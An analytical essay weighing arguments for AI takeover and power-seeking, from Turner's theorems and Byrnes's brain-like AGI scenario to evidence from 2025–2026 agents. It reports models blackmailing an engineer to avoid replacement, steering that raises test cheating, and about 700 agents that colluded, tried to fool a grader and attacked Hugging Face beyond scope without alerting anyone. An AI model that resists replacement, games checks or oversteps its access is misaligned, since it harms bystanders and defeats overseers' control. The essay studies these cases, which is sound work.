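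Random goals are also a strange assumption. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that developers don't pick goals blindly, and that we want to know what their actual choices would produce. If careful training gave 19 machines in 20 a goal that favoured shutdown on request, it wouldn't matter that three quarters of all possible goals favoured staying on. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good goals, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show it.

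The counting also depends on how one divides the world into states. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and staying out of it leads to three, then by the same reasoning Dreamland is best for ten goals in 13. Either we could make most machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems too easy, or a sensible machine would treat the ten states as much the same. In the second case, counting end states is a poor guide to what the machine would do.

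Finally, keeping options open falls far short of taking over. A machine might resist shutdown but otherwise leave people in charge. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense would also be just as useful for saving whales as for harming people. The theorem shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for survival, but not that a real machine is likely to overpower humanity.

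### Does a wish to dominate come from evolution?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In his view, the two go together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it does not determine what the goal is. In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, similarly argued in *Scientific American* that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads creatures to dominate others.

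Pinker is probably right about where the human appetite for status comes from. He and Bostrom also agree on the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence doesn't settle what an agent wants. Pinker concludes that a machine needn't want power, but Bostrom replies that it could have reasons to get power whatever its goals were.

Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Likewise, the paperclip machine seeks steel without any urge to dominate steelmakers. These examples are a good answer to Zador and LeCun. They explain why a machine might lack one motive for taking control, but it could have others.

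But the coffee robot's task lasts a few minutes, and fighting the staff would only delay it, so the argument needs a reason to expect machines with far-reaching goals. It also depends on how strongly those machines would want power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

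Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. Thorstad calls this the "wise fool" problem. The usual reply is that the machine might understand perfectly and not care, just as a tax lawyer can know what legislators intended and still look for the loophole. The reply is fair, but it assumes that a machine could learn what people value without coming to share any of those values. Whether this would happen depends on how the machine is trained.

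Training could also undermine the objection from evolution, because language models, which did not evolve themselves, learn from the writing of evolved humans, and that writing is full of rivalry and fear of death.

### Where unintended desires would come from

In Bostrom's story, the programmers choose the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that with modern methods nobody chooses the goal. Developers grow an AI rather than design it. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows what most of the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect systems that succeed at long, difficult tasks to behave as if they want things, because persistently working around obstacles helps them succeed.

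Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that what a system wants will usually differ from what its developers trained it for. Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet foods provided energy. But people ended up wanting the sweetness itself, and once they had the technology, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection favoured would have had little chance of predicting this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's desires to be similarly odd, and think very few odd desires would be best satisfied by a world full of happy, free people.

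Small versions of this have already happened. Thorstad describes a program that was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. The developers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another program learned to open chests with keys but also learned to pursue the keys themselves, so it collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. This second case is closer to the sugar example, because the reward was fine during training but the program learned to pursue something that only coincided with it.

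Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, and he expects such errors to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of situations. His point about training is stronger than his point about explanation, because being able to explain a mistaken desire doesn't remove it. A biologist who understands why people like sweet things may still prefer diet cola to water. Recent AI agents provide a better test of how far such errors persist, because they are far more capable than the key collector.

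The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, thinks evolution is a poor model of what AI developers do. Developers can test a system in many different environments, including ones meant to provoke bad behaviour, correct it in detail throughout its training, and look inside it to some extent. Natural selection had no foresight and could do none of this. These are real advantages, although researchers can still interpret only part of what happens inside current models.

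MacAskill also objects that the book treats imperfect goals as catastrophic ones. Thorstad makes the same point with a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Its goals aren't quite what anyone intended, but it has no evident reason to overthrow humanity. He says a machine would do that only if it cared far too little about whether it disempowered people, or wanted something else enough to outweigh its concern for them.

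The second possibility is easier to reach than it sounds. Even a machine that values human freedom as much as a trillion paperclips would take over if doing so let it make a quadrillion. If each additional paperclip mattered less to it than the last, the extra paperclips might never outweigh human freedom. So a small error in what a machine wants could be harmless or fatal, depending on whether it can ever have enough of what it wants.

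Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection to the case for testing is that all the tests happen while people can still correct the machine. The most important situation is the first in which they can't, and nobody can rehearse it safely. A machine that understood this could behave well until then. MacAskill replies that this objection assumes a sudden jump in ability. If machines become more powerful gradually, developers can learn from failures in weaker systems that closely resemble the stronger ones. Developers would have very little time for this if a brain in a box became superintelligent within weeks.

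## Brain-like AI: Steven Byrnes's 2025 version of the scenario

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks developers will have almost no time to learn from weaker versions of the most dangerous AI. In June 2025 he defended a version of the basement scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*. Its sequel, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), explains what he expects the machine to want.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AGI, a future kind of AI whose learning and motivation would work on the same principles as the human brain's. Unlike the scanned brains in Hanson's story, it would not be a copy of any person, and it need not have human drives. Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, though he estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect them to improve smoothly until they do. He guesses that brain-like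 AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2050, but admits that nobody knows.

### The cortex as proof

Byrnes thinks language models can't do some things that people can, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. People manage projects like this without a more intelligent species assigning them tasks. So some algorithm can do it, but he doubts that language models use that algorithm.

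He thinks the algorithm is mainly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. In his view, the cortex starts out with random connections and uses one general learning method for sight, speech and engineering. Some evidence supports this. Cortical circuits look much alike in areas that do very different jobs, and in blind people the areas that normally handle sight take on other work.

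Byrnes uses "simple(ish) core of intelligence" to mean the method of learning. An adult's brain contains a vast amount of detail, but the genome that specifies how to build it is fairly small. Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes stresses how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. People with the same brain design later invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

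If a machine had this core, nobody would need to adapt it to each new job. A person operating an unfamiliar robot remotely gets much better at it within hours, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without having learned a grammatical language from adults. He thinks a language model trained without any grammatical text would never start producing it.

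The brain shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but that algorithm may be too complex to find soon, or may not differ much from current machine learning. One reader of the post cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already explained much about how the cortex works. Byrnes points out that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do, and that a complete theory would work as a program with all the abilities of a real cortex. This is good evidence that something is missing, though the missing part may be small.

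### One graphics card

Byrnes guesses that a machine with human ability and speed would need only about one gaming graphics card, both to run and to train from scratch. He bases this on his views about which computations the brain performs. He also expects training to take about a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10²².

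Training on a single gaming card might take many months, so Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ten running at full speed would finish in about 23 days. His own estimate is a couple of weeks.

Ten H100s are about one two-millionth of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate for March 2026. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew how, and governments couldn't find them by watching large data centres. He also expects the world to have enough chips already to run hundreds of millions of human-level minds. That would weaken the common reassurance that an AI wouldn't kill the people who run its power stations and chip factories.

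The estimate is very uncertain. Another reader objected that counting arithmetic operations is the wrong measure, because the brain is especially good at passing signals between huge numbers of connections, and graphics cards are much worse at this. If so, the machine might need a large data centre, and most of the basement story would no longer hold.

### Thirty person-years

Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first clearly relevant brain-like system from superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast in which AI systems take over AI research. By his reading, crossing the same gap in that forecast takes millions of person-years, more than 30,000 times the top of his range.

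Byrnes starts counting time only once a system is clearly relevant, meaning it has done something impressive, such as useful research or work that opens a large new market. He thinks getting that far will be very hard, and researchers have tried for decades without success.

He gives several reasons for expecting the rest to be easy. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human writing, which produces results quickly but doesn't help it much to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

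Developers could also improve on the brain in ways that evolution couldn't. They could add neurons, speed them up, copy a trained system and let the copies share what they learn. They could make the system more interested in ideas and less interested in gossip. If they got stuck on a detail, Byrnes thinks they would find help in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about how the brain works.

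Finally, he challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name a bottleneck that would keep a system capable of impressive work from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and says he can't think of one.

### Why the jump needs no self-improvement

Yudkowsky's machine surpasses everyone else by rewriting its own code. Byrnes reaches nearly the same outcome without that step. He explains the difference with Bostrom's formula, in which the speed at which intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve.

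Suppose the effort is 10 and the difficulty is 100, so growth is 0.1. An AI that did research could raise the effort to 1,000, which would raise growth to 10. Growth would also reach 10 if the effort stayed at 10 and somebody found an approach with a difficulty of 1. *AI 2027* predicts the first kind of jump, and Byrnes expects the second.

Byrnes puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at two years or less. A single training run might even pass both points within a week. The AI could also improve itself, but he thinks this would only shorten an already short period. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it is excellent at everything else too.

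There might be no weaker version of the AI in public use to learn from. Engineers would rather work on the next easy improvement than on a product, and because training would be cheap, they would have little need for customers' money. A group with a long lead could slow down to run tests if it kept its method secret, but Byrnes thinks this would add months at best.

He also expects one AI to become able to defeat all its rivals. A sudden jump in ability would expose many opportunities that nobody had been clever enough to use, such as chips that are easy to hack and people who are easy to manipulate. The first AI to exploit them would become better at exploiting more. This scenario keeps all four assumptions of the brain in a box, though "one machine" is a slightly odd description, since Byrnes compares the AI to a million telepathic, sped-up clones of the mathematician John von Neumann.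 The clones count as one agent only if they keep wanting the same things.

### How the machine comes to want things

The sequel is about desire. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn by reinforcement, in which a signal called reward strengthens whatever led to it. In people, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply much of this signal through innate drives. Eating when hungry is good, for example, and pain is bad. Programmers would have to write a machine's drives as code, called the reward function.

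Suppose a company builds such a machine to run its online shop and writes a reward function that gives it a point for every recorded sale. It would come to want things in roughly four steps:

1. The learning system works out how the world behaves. It discovers that discounts attract customers, that managers approve budgets and that a database records the sales. None of this makes it want anything.
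2. A sale appears in the database, and the reward function gives it a point.
3. A second learned part, the evaluator, picks up on what tends to come before points. It starts to rate discounts highly, and later the money that pays for discounts.
4. The planner imagines various actions, checks how the evaluator rates each one and carries out the best.

The evaluator rates plans that the machine has never tried, so the machine can have ambitions that nobody gave it. For example, the evaluator might give a high rating to a plan to enter false sales in the database. Byrnes calls this kind of failure specification gaming, because the reward function actually rewards false entries. In one real case, a program learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

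The evaluator can also mispredict what the reward function will reward. The error usually gets corrected, because the machine tries its plan, gets no reward and updates. But the correction comes too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function or send a copy of the machine somewhere else. So the machine's final goals could differ from its reward. Similarly, many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although the drug would be very rewarding.

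### Ambition without concern for people

Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue takes a few minutes and that nobody minds. To a person with no social drives, these are only facts, useful if they happen to want ice cream themselves. Most people also feel a little of what Ahmed feels, or want to fit in with him, because evolution gave them drives that make other people matter to them.

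A brain-like machine without such drives would understand people very well, much as a hunter understands deer. It would cooperate while doing so benefited it, and Byrnes thinks people are wrong to assume it would continue once the benefit ended. Rewarding it for good behaviour wouldn't reliably help, because it would also learn from the same reward not to get caught.

The AI would be ambitious because developers want it to do jobs such as founding a company, which require it to care how things turn out months or years later. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that such an agent has reason to seek power. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could also care about how it acts, as a person can want to be a good friend, but only if its developers work out how to make it care.

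This lets him explain why today's chatbots seem fairly nice. A language model learns to write what people would write, and people who write kind words usually aren't hiding a plot. A brain-like machine would get none of its kindness from imitating human text. To illustrate how much imitation adds to a language model's ability, Byrnes makes up odds of a model solving a hard mathematical problem. They are 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after imitating human text and 30% after further training by reinforcement. He credits imitation with 99% of a model's ability, but by his own invented numbers it is about 95%, counted in powers of ten.

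Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. His comparison with evolution has two steps. Evolution shapes a person's drives, and those drives then shape what the person wants, such as sucralose. Byrnes thinks AI developers will write the drives themselves and so face only the second step. He estimates that the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody yet knows what those lines are.

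The argument is persuasive about a machine whose only drives concern sales or share prices, but it is less clear that developers would keep building such machines after seeing how early ones behaved. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects many of the methods for training, inspecting and restraining language models to carry over to the new kind of AI. Byrnes's answer depends on rapid development, which he expects to leave few early versions and little time to study them.

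### Hawkins's machine that wants nothing

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and computer entrepreneur, agrees with Byrnes that the cortex runs one learning method over and over, and that engineers could copy it within decades. But he doesn't expect the resulting AI to turn against people.

Hawkins thinks the cortex builds a model of the world that, like a map, has no goals. He thinks fear, hunger and greed come from older parts of the brain, which engineers needn't copy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, he accepts that an intelligent machine might sometimes refuse an order, as his car does when it brakes for an obstacle, but not because it has invented its own goals. He worries much more about people misusing such machines, and about machines that can reproduce without human help, which he thinks nobody should ever build.

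Byrnes agrees that a cortex on its own would want nothing, but he argues that nobody will be satisfied with one. Hawkins himself hopes to send thousands of robot engineers to prepare Mars for people, and they would do nothing unless they wanted to build something. Some part of the machine must therefore reward progress towards a habitat. If that part is simple code, it can't understand what a habitat is and will reward some rough substitute. If it is clever enough to understand, it needs goals of its own, and the same problem arises for those goals.

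A machine without reward or drives might also be much less intelligent. To solve a hard problem, a person has to choose which ideas to pursue and when to give up on one, and Byrnes thinks the brain makes these choices based on how rewarding it expects each thought to be.

Byrnes's argument is stronger. Hawkins describes a safe component, but the machines he looks forward to would contain more than that. Hawkins is right, though, that the drives are a separate part that somebody has to design, and Byrnes's modest optimism relies on the same point.

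### The case for a slower takeoff

Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply to the first post, in a comment underneath it. He expects a worse version of any new approach to come first. Companies would run that version on enormous clusters and combine it with language models, and it would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

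He doesn't think a simple core implies quick progress. He estimates that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but getting from the first ones to today's still took years of work. Byrnes's partial answer is that much of that time went into building data centres and training experts, and both now exist.

Greenblatt also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. Computers took many years to go from decent to superhuman play in chess and Go. He estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled player to far beyond the best human. In general, he expects a tenfold increase in computation to improve an AI that is level with top humans by only about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's abilities vary). He puts the whole climb in Go at about 5.5 standard deviations, which at that rate would take roughly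 38,000 times as much computation.

How serious this obstacle is depends on how much compute the first human-level system uses. If it trained on ten H100s, 38,000 times as much would be 380,000 H100s, about 7% of what the world's large data centres held in March 2026. A rich company could scale up that far in one step. If the first system already filled a large data centre, there would be almost no room left to scale up. So Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree mostly about how wasteful the first working version will be. Greenblatt's guess seems more likely, because the first versions of most machines are wasteful.

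Another reader argued that because natural selection keeps only changes that help immediately, the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements, perhaps 20, which researchers would have to find one at a time. A different reader replied that people who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. Byrnes thinks that the cortex matters most, and that AI researchers already know the other improvements or don't need them.

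He also pointed out that his estimate of 30 person-years counts only the work done after the new AI can do things that language models can't. This makes the estimate easier to defend but less informative. As language models improve, the new AI has to be more capable before the count starts, so less work remains to reach superintelligence, even if brain-like AI is no easier to build.

### The 2026 addition

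In July 2026, Byrnes added a note to the first post, discussing how language models had become cheaper to train. Many people think thousands of small discoveries have made training vastly more efficient. If so, a new kind of AI would probably need thousands of discoveries too, and its takeoff would be slow.

His note points to his work on large language models (LLMs), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), which argues that the small discoveries added up to much less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of his evidence. By an earlier estimate, training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from those years in small experiments and found less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold.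 According to Byrnes, most of the rest came from two changes that matter more as models get larger: a new design called the Transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better training text for 8, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better learning methods for only 5. The factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit that figure and didn't check them in detail.

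By contrast, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), found that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year among models from 2023 to 2025. At the higher rate, it halves about every two months. Some of this drop may come from better training text, including text written by stronger models, and Byrnes counts those gains separately. But if much of it comes from better learning methods, there was still a lot to discover years after the Transformer was introduced, and the same could be true of brain-like AI.

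Byrnes doesn't think the history of language models is strong evidence either way, and he notes that he has never trained one. He still expects brain-like AI to progress faster, because it wouldn't depend on huge collections of text and each experiment would need little computing power. The second reason depends on whether he is right about the graphics card.

### What would prove him wrong

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would not become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever". He didn't argue for this in the post, and he expected the world to find out quite soon.

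Language models' scores on Epoch AI's index have kept rising since Byrnes made his argument. He expects imitation to take models only to somewhere near the edge of human knowledge, and a test with known answers can't show whether a model has gone past it, so the higher scores don't refute him. His prediction that language models would remain research aids, like search engines or code editors, looks weaker, because they can finish longer and longer jobs on their own.

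If a language model did found and run that billion-dollar company without help, Byrnes would be wrong about what such models can do, but he could still fear what they would want. He expects that a language model could get that far only through much more reinforcement and continual learning, which would leave it with much less of the kindness it picks up from human writing. But this development would happen in the world's largest data centres, where governments and rivals could see it, not in a basement.

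His forecast of a sudden jump is harder to test. He expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so several more years without impressive results would be very little evidence against him. Stronger evidence would be a brain-like system that clearly overtook language models but then needed hundreds of person-years of work to get much further, or one that reached human level only with a giant computing cluster. His account of motivation would be hard to defend if a capable machine trained purely by reinforcement, with no social drives and no human writing to imitate, kept treating people well when it had nothing to gain and nobody could catch it.

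## AI agents of 2025 and 2026: do present systems act on desires of their own?

Byrnes expects dangerous desires to come from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. But companies already use language models as agents, giving them tools such as email accounts and leaving them to work alone for hours or days. Some of these agents have done harmful things that nobody asked for, which raises the question of whether they want anything themselves.

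It is hard to tell whether present AI agents act on desires of their own, because a language model usually starts work with instructions in its prompt. A goal looks like the model's own if it did not come from the prompt and persists across different situations and despite instructions against it.

Suppose an agent that books travel keeps choosing trains over planes. If it does this because a customer asked for low emissions, the goal is the customer's. But if it chooses trains for everyone, including people who never mention emissions, and continues after one of them asks for the fastest journey, the goal looks like its own. A goal the agent picked up in training can still be its own, just as people's taste for sugar is their own even though it came from evolution.

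This test is stricter than the common theory of desire, which requires only a disposition to act. A weak desire could fail it, as when a smoker obeys a no-smoking sign. A habit might pass it, if the agent had only learned to press the button for trains. A route without trains would separate desire from habit, because an agent that wanted low emissions would look for a coach, while one with only the habit would have no reason to prefer a coach to a plane.

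### Blackmail in an imaginary company

Anthropic's experiments in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) are the best-known evidence that models will act against the people they work for. The researchers tested 16 leading models from several developers. They gave each model a harmless business goal at a fictional company and let it read sensitive information and send emails on its own. They varied whether that goal conflicted with what the company now wanted, and whether the company was about to replace the model.

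One scenario came from earlier tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post named after the study, quotes the company's description of those tests. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail the engineer.

In a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic reports that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributes these choices to deliberate reasoning, not confusion. A chart in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a repost of the findings, marks potential problems when there was a conflict, a threat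 or both, and no problem when there was neither.

When the only pressure was a conflict of goals, the prompt had supplied the model's goal, so blackmail to protect it looks like taking an assigned task much too far. Resistance to being replaced is better evidence of a desire to survive, because nobody had told the models to preserve themselves. But a model might resist only because it couldn't do its job after being replaced, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

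A more mundane explanation is that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic reused versions of the blackmail scenario in its 2026 study of emotion patterns. In one, an AI called Alex learns at 4:53 pm that new restrictions on it will start at 5 pm. It has just read an email in which the executive responsible for them begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. Language models learn from human writing, and a thriller character who knew this secret and had seven minutes left would probably use it for blackmail.

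An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in a version of the scenario where the executive was about to replace Alex. The finished model never did, which Anthropic attributes to the model being too aware that it was in a test.

Artificial tests can be useful, as car crash tests are, but a language model, unlike a car, may behave differently when it is being tested. So neither the finished model's clean record nor the early version's 22% shows how that model would behave in a real company. When Anthropic published the 2025 experiments, it knew of no real case.

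The rate of blackmail also depended on how the scene was written, varying across six versions of the prompt that Anthropic ran 50 times each. The models acted against their employer's interests, but that is different from keeping a goal after being told to drop it. These experiments are good evidence that models can find harmful means to an end under pressure, but weak evidence that they have a lasting desire to survive.

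### What the emotion patterns change

In the same 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers looked at what happens inside a model when it makes these choices. To find the pattern of activity linked to each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels that emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or about 205,000 in all. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. Then they subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left the activity distinctive to each one, such as desperation.

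The researchers checked that the patterns responded to more than emotional words. For example, they took a sentence about using a painkiller for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The strength of the patterns changed with the dose.

The researchers could also strengthen a pattern by adding a little of it to the model's internal activity while it worked. In the replacement scenario, the amount added was 5% of the activity's usual size. Adding the "desperate" pattern alone raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and subtracting only the "calm" pattern raised it to 66%.

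A second experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that could be passed only by cheating. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. It could cheat by noticing that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and using a formula that would give wrong answers for most other lists. The model did this 30% of the time without interference, always when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and never when they weakened it. Across all seven tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time at the weakest setting and about 70% of the time at the strongest.

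Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so negative feelings didn't always make the model behave worse. A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but with more anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with.

This is strong evidence that the patterns affect what the model does, but, as Anthropic says, it doesn't imply that the model has any subjective experience. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters to the current passage, including those of other people and fictional characters. Anthropic found no lasting internal activity that tracked the assistant's own mood.

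The patterns are not goals either. The desperation pattern changed how far the model would go to get something, but the scenario still determined what the model could try to get.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing for desires. Researchers gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, asked which it would prefer, and turned the answers into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The prompt didn't tell the model what to prefer. Most of the preferences were similar before the company trained it to be an assistant, although that training lowered its preference for harmful tasks.

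But stating a preference requires no sacrifice, so a person may say he would rather read Tolstoy and then watch television all evening. The experiment didn't measure whether the model would give up anything to get the activities it rated highly, or whether it would still choose them after someone told it not to.

### The Hugging Face incident

In an incident in July 2026, AI agents did much more than state preferences. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

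About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

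Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the hidden text without breaking into anything. However, they believed the grader would read their records and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and came to think that data at Hugging Face might reveal how it worked. METR concludes that learning how the grader worked seems to have been the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers.

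METR had an AI sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason. The AI found that 97 mentioned an interest in the grader, 89 an interest in solutions or other agents' records, 66 a desire for shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 a desire to help other agents or strengthen the group.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose copies took part in the attack, did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. The reasons an agent writes down may also be incomplete. In Anthropic's programming experiment, strengthening desperation made the model cheat more, with no visible sign of emotion in what it wrote.

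Early coverage was more charitable to the agents. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The first claim is weaker than the second, because METR found agents noting that the user had authorised them to attack only the practice server. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

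Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a proposal to email a stranger asking for access to data. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

These agents pursued a goal that did not come from their prompt. They sought a passing grade by any method, although they had been instructed to use the specified flaw and told that other methods would fail. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces this partly to training. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

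The behaviour also persisted across different tasks. OpenAI's agents first left one another notes in May, during training, when one needed a missing file about proteins. OpenAI erased a later message board on 6 July, and by 8 July new agents had built another. METR mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. But most of these cases involve agents that were stuck, so they reveal little about what those agents would do with a task they could finish.

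The evidence about contrary instructions is mixed. The agents knowingly broke the rules of their task, but OpenAI later tested them with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product. In these preliminary experiments, their tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

OpenAI has an interest in this result, and it changed the software along with the instructions, so the instructions may be only part of the cause. Still, a goal that an agent nearly always abandons in a different set-up isn't very persistent. That is only moderately reassuring, since a 1% rate among 700 attackers would still leave seven.

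### Seven hundred copies

A group of 700 agents does not closely resemble one self-contained mind. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They worked rather like a company. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others specialised in parts of the attack or recruited volunteers for risky experiments.

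At least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that the others could check who had written a message, which a single mind would not need to do. The agents also quarrelled, duplicated work and apologised for false alarms. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even with a lot of time. This is closer to Hanson's view that ability comes from many parts sharing what they learn than to Yudkowsky's scenario of a single machine in a basement.

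But the copies also had a lot in common. They often understood messages so short that an outsider could hardly follow them. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board well before the attack soon joined it. So a large group of copies might act like one agent, as Byrnes expects of his million clones, provided they keep wanting the same things.

These agents didn't guard their own existence very closely. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of success or end their run, so that the others could learn from the result. Many had little working time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances. One that still had a great deal of time hesitated because it would be giving up its chance of success, but it agreed after other agents urged it to.

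This counts against a strong survival instinct, but not against having goals, which the remaining copies could still pursue.

### Learned habits or independent goals?

OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were applying habits from training in an unusual situation. The company had trained the research model to persist and collaborate, and had unintentionally rewarded it for cheating. It then gave many copies of the model tasks that they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to work.

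The agents' attempts at concealment also fit this explanation. They put great effort into fooling the automatic grader, but METR found only rare and weak signs of intent to fool people. We would expect this if their training had mostly taught them to satisfy graders. When other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the practice programs, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack.

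Some of the behaviour looks more like the start of independent goals. The agents understood the rules and overrode them. They collected access and credentials, sometimes without knowing how they would use them, and they helped one another to their own disadvantage, though their original instructions didn't require it. Training in collaboration might explain the helping, as OpenAI believes, but METR did not investigate this.

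Learned habits explain more of the evidence, though calling them "just habits" would be too dismissive. The travel agent with a habit presses the same button every time, whereas these agents kept inventing new ways to get a passing grade whenever the old ones failed. On the common theory of desire, that is roughly what it means to want something. Their desires seem to have been narrow, since there is little sign that they cared about anything beyond the test, but they still caused serious harm to a company that had nothing to do with it.

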